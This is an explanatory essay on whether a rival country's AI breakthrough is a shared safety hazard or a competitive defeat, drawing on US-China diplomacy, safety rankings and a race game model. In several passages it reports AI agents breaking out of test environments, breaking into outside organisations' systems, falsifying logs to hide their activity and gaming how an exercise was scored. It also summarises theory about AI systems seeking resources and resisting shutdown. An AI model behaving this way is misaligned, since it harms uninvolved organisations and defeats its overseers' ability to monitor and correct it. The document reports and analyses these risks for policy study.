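# Treating a Foreign AI Breakthrough as a Shared Safety Hazard Rather Than a Competitive Defeat

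## What does it mean to treat a rival's AI breakthrough as a shared hazard?

Governments competing over artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how to react when a rival country's developers suddenly pull ahead. Officials in Beijing faced that decision on April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a round-up of Chinese reactions, the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg, escaped from a closed test environment and leaked information onto the open internet. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The group included Apple, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese companies.

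Two advisers could report on this to the Chinese leadership in different ways. The first says that the Americans now hold a tool that China lacks, that they could use it against Chinese banks and ministries, and that China will be weak until it has an equivalent. She wants more chips and money for Chinese laboratories and fewer rules restricting them. The second adviser accepts all of that but also worries about accidents and theft. The model has already escaped its test environment once, and if criminals steal or copy it, they can attack a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Chicago. American officials presumably fear the same thing. He wants to ask Washington how it tests such models and to agree on whom each government should call when one causes an accident.

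Here, an AI breakthrough means a sudden advance, public or secret, that changes how far one country's AI systems are ahead of or behind another's. An adviser who treats a rival's breakthrough as a competitive defeat presents it as a loss of position that calls for catching up or pulling ahead. An adviser who treats it as a shared hazard presents it as a danger to both countries that calls for joint safety measures.

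They agree about what Mythos can do but disagree about which of its consequences belong in the assessment. The first adviser counts relative position, meaning who has the capability and how long China will need to match it, and gives little weight to theft by criminals. The second counts harm, whoever suffers it, and is hardly concerned with how laboratories rank. What a government decides to count largely determines its response, because a telephone line to Washington wouldn't restore a lost position, and building a second Mythos wouldn't keep the first from leaking. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that when officials think of AI as a race to win, speed becomes the priority and sharing information about risks becomes politically awkward.

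Governments rarely settle on one view of a rival's breakthrough. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic was denying China access to it. They also wanted a "win-win" approach at the AI talks planned with Washington.

The positions could also reverse. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional case in which the Chinese company Z.ai releases a model as capable as Mythos for anyone to download. Within days, security specialists in both countries discover that it finds unknown software flaws and rush to warn their governments. Businesses abroad switch to it because it is cheap. An American official could see the switch as a competitive defeat, but the software flaws are a problem for Beijing too, since attackers anywhere can now use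 the model against Chinese networks.

### Frontier models and the people who build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts prepared with nominees from more than 30 countries, focuses on frontier models because new risks tend to appear in them first. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months. In June 2026 a cofounder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year.

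Nearly all the major developers relevant here are American or Chinese. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American ones, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI belongs on the list too. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai. As of late 2026 the United States leads, though the size of its lead is disputed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that measures of general capability have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while people in Washington still talk as if China were about to overtake the United States. But by some accounts, Moonshot's latest system matches some of the best American models.

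The two industries also release their models differently, which affects the hazard. American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own computers. Chinese companies tend to release open-weight models, publishing the numerical parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

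### Misuse and loss of control

The second adviser had two dangers in mind. One is misuse, which means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for example to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. There is solid evidence for some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task on its own over many steps) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make such weapons.

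Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Some specialists reserve the term for extreme cases, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Others prefer a scale, such as the one described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which ranks events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. Mere deviation is the lowest level and covers events that do little harm and are easy to interrupt. Bounded loss of control involves severe harm that people can end, and strict loss of control, the highest level, involves severe harm that they can't.

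An incident on the lower part of that scale has happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The likelihood of anything worse is much less certain. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving developers or copying oneself to other machines, and rated the case "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 at the latest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines loss of control in a more extreme way, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Its evidence stops in December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. The shared-hazard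 framing therefore starts from one danger that investigators have documented and another that rests partly on theory and on laboratory tests of older models.

### What each reading recommends

If a country sees a rival's AI breakthrough as a competitive defeat, the obvious response is to accelerate, through faster development, more spending or fewer safety requirements at home. A White House spokesperson expressed this response plainly in the summer of 2026, when she told reporters that the administration was "doubling down on innovation" to widen the American lead. Acceleration goes together with denial controls, which keep chips, models or knowledge from the rival. The best-known are the American restrictions on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Companies impose such controls too. In 2025, Anthropic blocked its services from Chinese-controlled firms.

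The shared-hazard reading leads to a different set of measures:

- Joint evaluation: two or more countries test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, either together or separately by methods they have agreed.
- An incident channel: a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack, like the one Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.
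- Proliferation controls: measures that keep dangerous AI capabilities from third parties such as criminals, terrorists or other states.

Proliferation controls and denial controls can look identical from outside. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two of its frontier models to foreign entities anywhere in the world. Such an order would keep the models from both criminal gangs and the Chinese government. Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, which could also serve either purpose. A rough test is whether a government would welcome the same measure from its rival. If the worry is theft by criminals, the United States would presumably welcome better security at Chinese laboratories, but it has no reason to want China to impose similar chip restrictions on American companies.

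A government can draw on both sets, and the United States and China do. They have agreed to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected those talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had stepped up its technology restrictions on China only days earlier (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

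### The security dilemma

The first adviser's programme can lead to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and both end up worse off, even if neither wants a conflict. American companies that used Mythos to repair their own software were defending themselves. But a model that finds flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, and an official in Beijing can't see from outside which the Americans intend. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. If China responds by hurrying to build its own equivalent, American networks become less safe, and American officials have a new reason to speed up. Xiao thinks talk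 of a race makes this worse because it encourages officials to read even precautionary measures as offensive moves.

### Who argues for which reading

Advocates of American primacy mostly accept that AI is dangerous. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel agrees that the dangers "demand superpower cooperation" but argues that China won't cooperate. Without cooperation, he thinks, even near-equality is dangerous because it would probably start a race to the bottom in standards. He also thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest single source of catastrophic risk. He therefore concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can, and that spreading American AI around the world may do more for safety than a limited agreement with Beijing. His argument depends mostly on the claim that China won't cooperate. The 2026 talks are slight evidence against that claim, but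 Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, suspects that their modest results are already close to the most the relationship will allow. Drexel still wants Washington to continue diplomacy on military AI and, more quietly, on AI safety.

A second argument for primacy comes from people who want to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to pace their progress, but added that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if no lead is ever sufficient, developers never slow down and the policy is the same as acceleration.

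Many safety researchers routinely work across the U.S.-China divide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a common scientific agenda that includes assessing loss-of-control risk. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that leading scientists from both countries meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss extreme risks. He compares frontier safety to preventing accidental nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted while remaining enemies. He also cautions that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give those up.

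Chinese leaders now readily describe AI as a shared hazard. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This language is fairly new. At the first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser at the time, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

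The suspicion has persisted despite the change of language. When Anthropic urged Washington in May 2026 to do more to slow Chinese AI, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised the company for not advocating dialogue. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, the state-run China Daily called it a manoeuvre "to blunt China's AI advance". Its article, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, also says that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes shared risks harder to manage. Some Americans are just as wary of China. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most powerful AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as its officials have claimed.

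Each side has a reason unrelated to safety to support joint restraint. A country that is behind gains time from any restraint that binds the leader, and the leader gains from restraint that keeps it ahead. Officials' statements about shared danger are therefore weak evidence of what they believe. The measures a government is willing to accept for itself are better evidence.

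## Which dangers of a rival's advance are shared, and which fall on one side?

The shared-hazard framing assumes that the risks of AI don't depend on nationality, which its supporters often treat as obvious. This could mean that a dangerous model built in any country can hurt people anywhere, or that models from every country are equally likely to cause harm. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second. An American official might agree that a runaway Chinese model would damage American networks, but still think Chinese laboratories are much more likely than American ones to produce one.

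A rival's AI breakthrough could lead to loss of control, misuse by third parties such as criminals, accidents in a crisis, or the rival state using AI against others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a similar list that includes loss of control, misuse, great-power war and lasting authoritarian rule. For each danger, it matters who would get hurt and whether the rival would want to prevent the harm anyway. If the rival would, the other country only has to help; otherwise, that country has to offer something in return or defend itself.

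### Loss of control

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding behaviour that resembles what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could become dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a system with a goal its developers didn't intend would have an incentive to gain resources and resist being switched off. If it were capable enough, it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running.

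In the extreme case, a country loses control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Everyone bears the harm, including that country's own people, so the rival has a strong reason of its own to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues argue that because no state gains when a rival loses control, every state has an incentive to share safety techniques that work, even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

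A government can want to avoid a disaster and still do too little to prevent it. A country that hurries keeps most of the benefits, while some of the harm from an accident falls abroad. Its leaders may also think defeat is worse than the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

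### The incidents of 2026

Several smaller failures in 2026 showed how a company's mistakes can harm outsiders. In June, AI agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation. In July, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

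None of these cases was a catastrophe, but they show that a developer's mistake can harm an organisation that had no part in its tests and no say in its precautions. The Medicare case probably also crossed a national border, since none of the major developers is Australian. These cases don't prove that an accident in the United States would reach China, or the reverse, but nothing about how the agents travelled would have kept them in one country.

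The Hugging Face case also somewhat supports the theory. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get reward.

It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, and experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme case is. Barnett and Scher think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, the default outcome is loss of control, probably followed by human extinction. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a system that, by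 assumption, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply, correctly, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, but this doesn't show that the threat is probable.

Chinese institutions are divided too, or at least changing their minds. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The disagreement matters for cooperation because two governments that both want to avoid a disaster won't make the same sacrifices to prevent it if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand.

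### Misuse by third parties

Criminals and terrorists could use a copied model against either country, and models are quickly becoming more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that normally require ten years' experience. In 2023 they could complete only tasks that required less than a year's experience. AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, so neither country can assume that a model's refusals will stop attackers from misusing it.

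China has its own reasons to worry about AI misuse. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a new Chinese roadmap for technical standards showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. In August 2026, Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected partners would get access first, much as with Mythos. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

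Two weeks is not long before a release that nobody can undo. The rival also has less reason to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. If a Chinese company earns goodwill and customers by giving its models away, and criminals use them mainly against foreigners, China gets much of the benefit while other countries suffer much of the harm. An American company that sells a poorly protected model is in the same position.

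### Accidents in a crisis

Suppose that during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials in Beijing find intruders in a military network. The intruders could be American forces preparing an attack or AI agents that have escaped from a test in California. It might take days to find out which. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

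Rendall and colleagues describe other ways AI could cause a war that neither government wants. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions. Commanders may rely too heavily on systems that an enemy can manipulate. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so both sides could believe they would win. A weaker state that thought it was losing ground might even automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

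People in both countries would suffer in such a war, along with many others if it became nuclear, so each government has a strong reason to prevent an accidental one. But each also wants to prevail. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a Soviet gain, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. They think a deliberate preventive attack is hard to imagine at present, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one government could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

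### Use by the rival state

When a state uses a better model to spy on, attack or coerce others, the harm falls on its targets, and the state has no reason to refrain except fear of retaliation. The competitive-defeat framing is largely right in these cases. ARI's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* (2025) describes one example, the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, which was allegedly state-backed.

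Military advantage is relative, so if China gets better at breaking into American networks, the United States is worse off even if every Chinese model is secure and does exactly what its operators want. Good testing of those models might make things worse for the United States by making them more reliable weapons. Economic losses are less one-sided. An American software company may lose customers to a better Chinese model, but American hospitals could benefit from using it.

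Advocates of racing fear that the first state to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of every other state. AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but agree that a hostile state with such an advantage would be a grave threat. However, they doubt that AGI would provide it. If it doesn't, they argue, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers can resist together and may catch up.

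Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. People in third countries have even less reason to regard either rival's victory as safe. Washington and Beijing still have reason to fear each other's lead, and joint evaluation and incident channels would do little to reduce that fear.

### The triple-risk argument

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues ask what happens when a government responds to this fear by racing to superintelligence. They distinguish the risks of losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and could fall on the winner as well.

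The paper argues that at most one country can win an AI race, and it may not be the United States. Trying to win makes war more likely because it speeds up military automation and makes each side afraid of being overtaken. It also makes loss of control more likely. Building powerful AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race takes time and money away from safety research. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the rivals to work together on safety. The paper concludes that the United States should avoid provoking a race and put safety first, working with China where possible and acting alone if necessary.

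The argument is that acceleration reduces one danger, which falls on the loser, but increases two that fall on everybody. Whether that trade is a bad one depends on how large the dangers are, which nobody can measure. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and Chinese domination is quite likely could accept this whole argument and still choose to race.

The paper also relies on Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. If China is doing so in secret, American restraint can't prevent the race, although racing would still make an accident more likely.

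Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. Like Amodei, he wanted the United States to have a large lead so that developers could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States gained that lead, that Washington could then impose a safety regime on Beijing without unacceptable consequences, and that Washington would care enough about safety to try. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. A later administration might care more, but it would still have to deal with a frightened, nuclear-armed China.

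Their argument fits a breakthrough like Mythos less well. They write about superintelligence and say little about criminals, who were the more immediate worry with Mythos. They also don't address the possibility that one country's developers are more careful than the other's.

### Are Chinese developers less careful than American ones?

If Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, a Chinese breakthrough is more dangerous than an American one. Drexel gives this as one of his reasons for supporting American primacy.

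The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and it grades severely. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta was fourth, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba, then Elon Musk's xAI. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.

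None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, compared with 15 of the 30 agents overall. Some Chinese companies may have precautions they don't publish.

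A safety framework is weak evidence of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and gave them a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored only 54%. The Future of Life Institute reported that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development when their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is some evidence, from the companies with the best grades, that racing erodes safety.

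Chinese developers face more legal requirements than American ones. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, citing binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But these rules cover only part of the danger. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories too little computing power for safety tests, but they also wanted those restrictions lifted.

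As of 2025, testing for dangerous abilities was less established in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory was using methods similar to American and British ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Compliance among companies in other countries was uneven.

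Tests of the models are more informative than documents. Concordia AI, which has no obvious reason to favor American companies, compared several model families in 2025. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports consistently low risk scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in risk that later subsided, at least in some areas. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a Chinese research institute also tested 15 domestic models in July 2025 and rated nine as medium risk and two as high.

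A more recent experiment suggests that a model's safety depends more on the company that made it than on the country it comes from. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents in a simulated office. A simulated user first asked for harmless changes to files and later slipped in a dangerous request, such as weakening an approval rule. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state. The lowest and highest failure rates both came from American models, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 20.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 92.9%. Seed 2.0 Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance, failed more than 80% of the time. In scenarios about loss of control, every model failed at least 70% of the time. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

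On this evidence, the leading American developers test and disclose more than their Chinese counterparts, but xAI's failing grade makes it hard to say the same of American developers in general. Good grades also don't mean that accidents are unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top of the index, but their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The two companies run some of the world's most capable agents, which can do more damage when a precaution fails, and they also disclosed what happened. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next serious accident is more likely to start in California than in Hangzhou.

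Even if Drexel is right about Chinese safety culture, his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. If Chinese laboratories are careless, Americans have a reason to want them to stay behind, but just as good a reason to want them to test their models properly, because Americans could be among the victims if they don't.

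## Why does a rival's lead push governments to speed up, and what could reassure them?

Two governments can each want careful testing in both countries and still rush each other into doing less of it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains how this happens even between states that don't want to attack anyone. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between them. A policy that works well if the other side cooperates may be disastrous if it doesn't, so each state prepares for the bad case, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

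One of Jervis's examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis agreed that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but thought the British often forgot that their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

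Officials make this mistake because they know their own intentions and assume that others do too. A rival's objections then look like proof of the rival's guilt. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any country claiming to feel threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. An American official who thinks of Mythos as a tool for repairing software could easily take Chinese alarm as a sign of guilt.

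Governments can also mistake an aggressive rival for a frightened one. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as if he had limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether a particular rival is frightened or aggressive.

### When the same model attacks and defends

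According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether outsiders can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself without being able to conquer its neighbours, and it loses little by waiting. If outsiders can tell the steps apart, a state can show that it is peaceful by what it buys. Cooperation is easiest when both conditions hold and hardest when neither does, because a frightened state then has to protect itself with the same things an aggressor would want.

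AI does poorly on the second condition because the same model can repair software or attack it, as with Mythos, and the chips, engineers and test scores look the same from abroad in either case. Outsiders can learn slightly more from what a company does with a model. Chinese officials could read about Anthropic's repair programme, and Chinese users of the repaired software presumably benefited from it, but this didn't rule out secret use of the model by an American intelligence agency.

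Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage. Even if the fears are unjustified, a government that expected a disarming strike might be quick to shoot in a crisis.

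With software, whether a new model helps attackers or defenders may depend on who gets it first. An attacker can exploit a flaw that nobody else knows about until the maker fixes it and users install the fix. Early access to Mythos therefore helped companies that had it defend themselves. But the same release helped attackers against a Chinese bank running software that nobody in the programme was checking.

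How much a state would lose if its rival cheated also matters. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, so a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials had this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The dispute over superintelligence is similar. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI might bring dominance only to a state that is far ahead, and that a rival could prevent this by stealing or copying its models. If they are right, a government that falls a few months behind has time to respond, though it might not if AI could improve itself very quickly.

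### The case for speeding up

If China will build a superintelligence whatever the United States does, an American halt would give up the chance to build it first without removing the danger of losing control, because Chinese developers could lose control too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they present the argument that joining a race already under way might add only slightly to its risks while greatly reducing the chance that the rival ends up dominant.

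Stopping AI development might even leave the world less safe. Safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a country that stops may also fall behind in learning how to control AI. If it was the more careful of the two, only the less careful country would still be developing advanced AI.

A government could take the danger of AI seriously and still speed up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that could end humanity. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so they take the 10% risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took a different view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn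 up the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government that puts national survival first may consider foreign domination as bad as extinction.

The calculation depends on the 20% and assumes that nothing the United States does will change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no government can be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to do so. They take no position on what a government should do if it could be certain. In 2025 they saw few signs of a race to AGI. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many frontier models. Washington's licensing order to Anthropic suggests that this has begun to change.

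People who favour racing can point to some evidence about China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. However, Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. An American official could hardly ignore Alibaba's plan, even though it is one company's plan and not a national programme.

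Arguments for racing often leave out the possibility that neither side races. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned that neither country might build. People who ask only whether the United States or China should win the AI race make the same omission.

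### A game that includes mutual restraint

Suppose two states each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race towards a very powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race without a catastrophe is worth 5 on average. In a catastrophe, each loses 50. The chance of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument, not to estimate the real dangers.

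If the rival holds back, a state can hold back too and get 6, or race and get:

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

Holding back is better when 6 is more than 10 − 60q, which means when q is more than 4/60, or about 6.7%.

If the rival races, holding back is worth −50q, because the state either loses and gets nothing or shares in the catastrophe. Racing is worth:

5(1 − p) − 50p = 5 − 55p

Holding back is then better only if 55p − 50q exceeds 5. The table gives the expected value to one state for three sets of estimates.

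| Estimates | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 3% | 6 | 8.2 | 2.25 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 15%, q = 10% | 6 | 4 | −3.25 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| p = 30%, q = 10% | 6 | 4 | −11.5 | −5 | Restraint always pays |

With the lowest estimates, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8.2 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.25 rather than −1.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2.25, although both would get 6 if neither raced. Trust doesn't help in this prisoner's dilemma, because even a state that is sure its rival will hold back gains by racing.

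Jervis points out that if the same two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each has a reason to cooperate now so as not to lose the other's cooperation later. This might work for a series of models like Mythos, each worth a few months' advantage, but not for a superintelligence that settled the contest at once.

With the middle estimates, each side prefers to do whatever the other does. Jervis illustrates this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of a stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but he will stay only if he expects the others to.

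The worse defeat would be, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 6t − 5(1 − t) and racing is worth 4t − 3.25(1 − t), so holding back is better once t is above about 47%. But suppose that defeat means subjugation and is worth −20 rather than 0. The average value of a two-sided race then drops from 5 to −5, and the state has to be about 85% sure of its rival. The 4/60 threshold doesn't change, because it compares only victory and mutual restraint. In this game, fear of losing pushes a state to race only by making it unwilling to bet that its rival will hold back.

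Under the highest risk estimates, a state should hold back even if its rival doesn't, because it would rather lose and face a 10% risk of catastrophe than compete and face a 30% risk.

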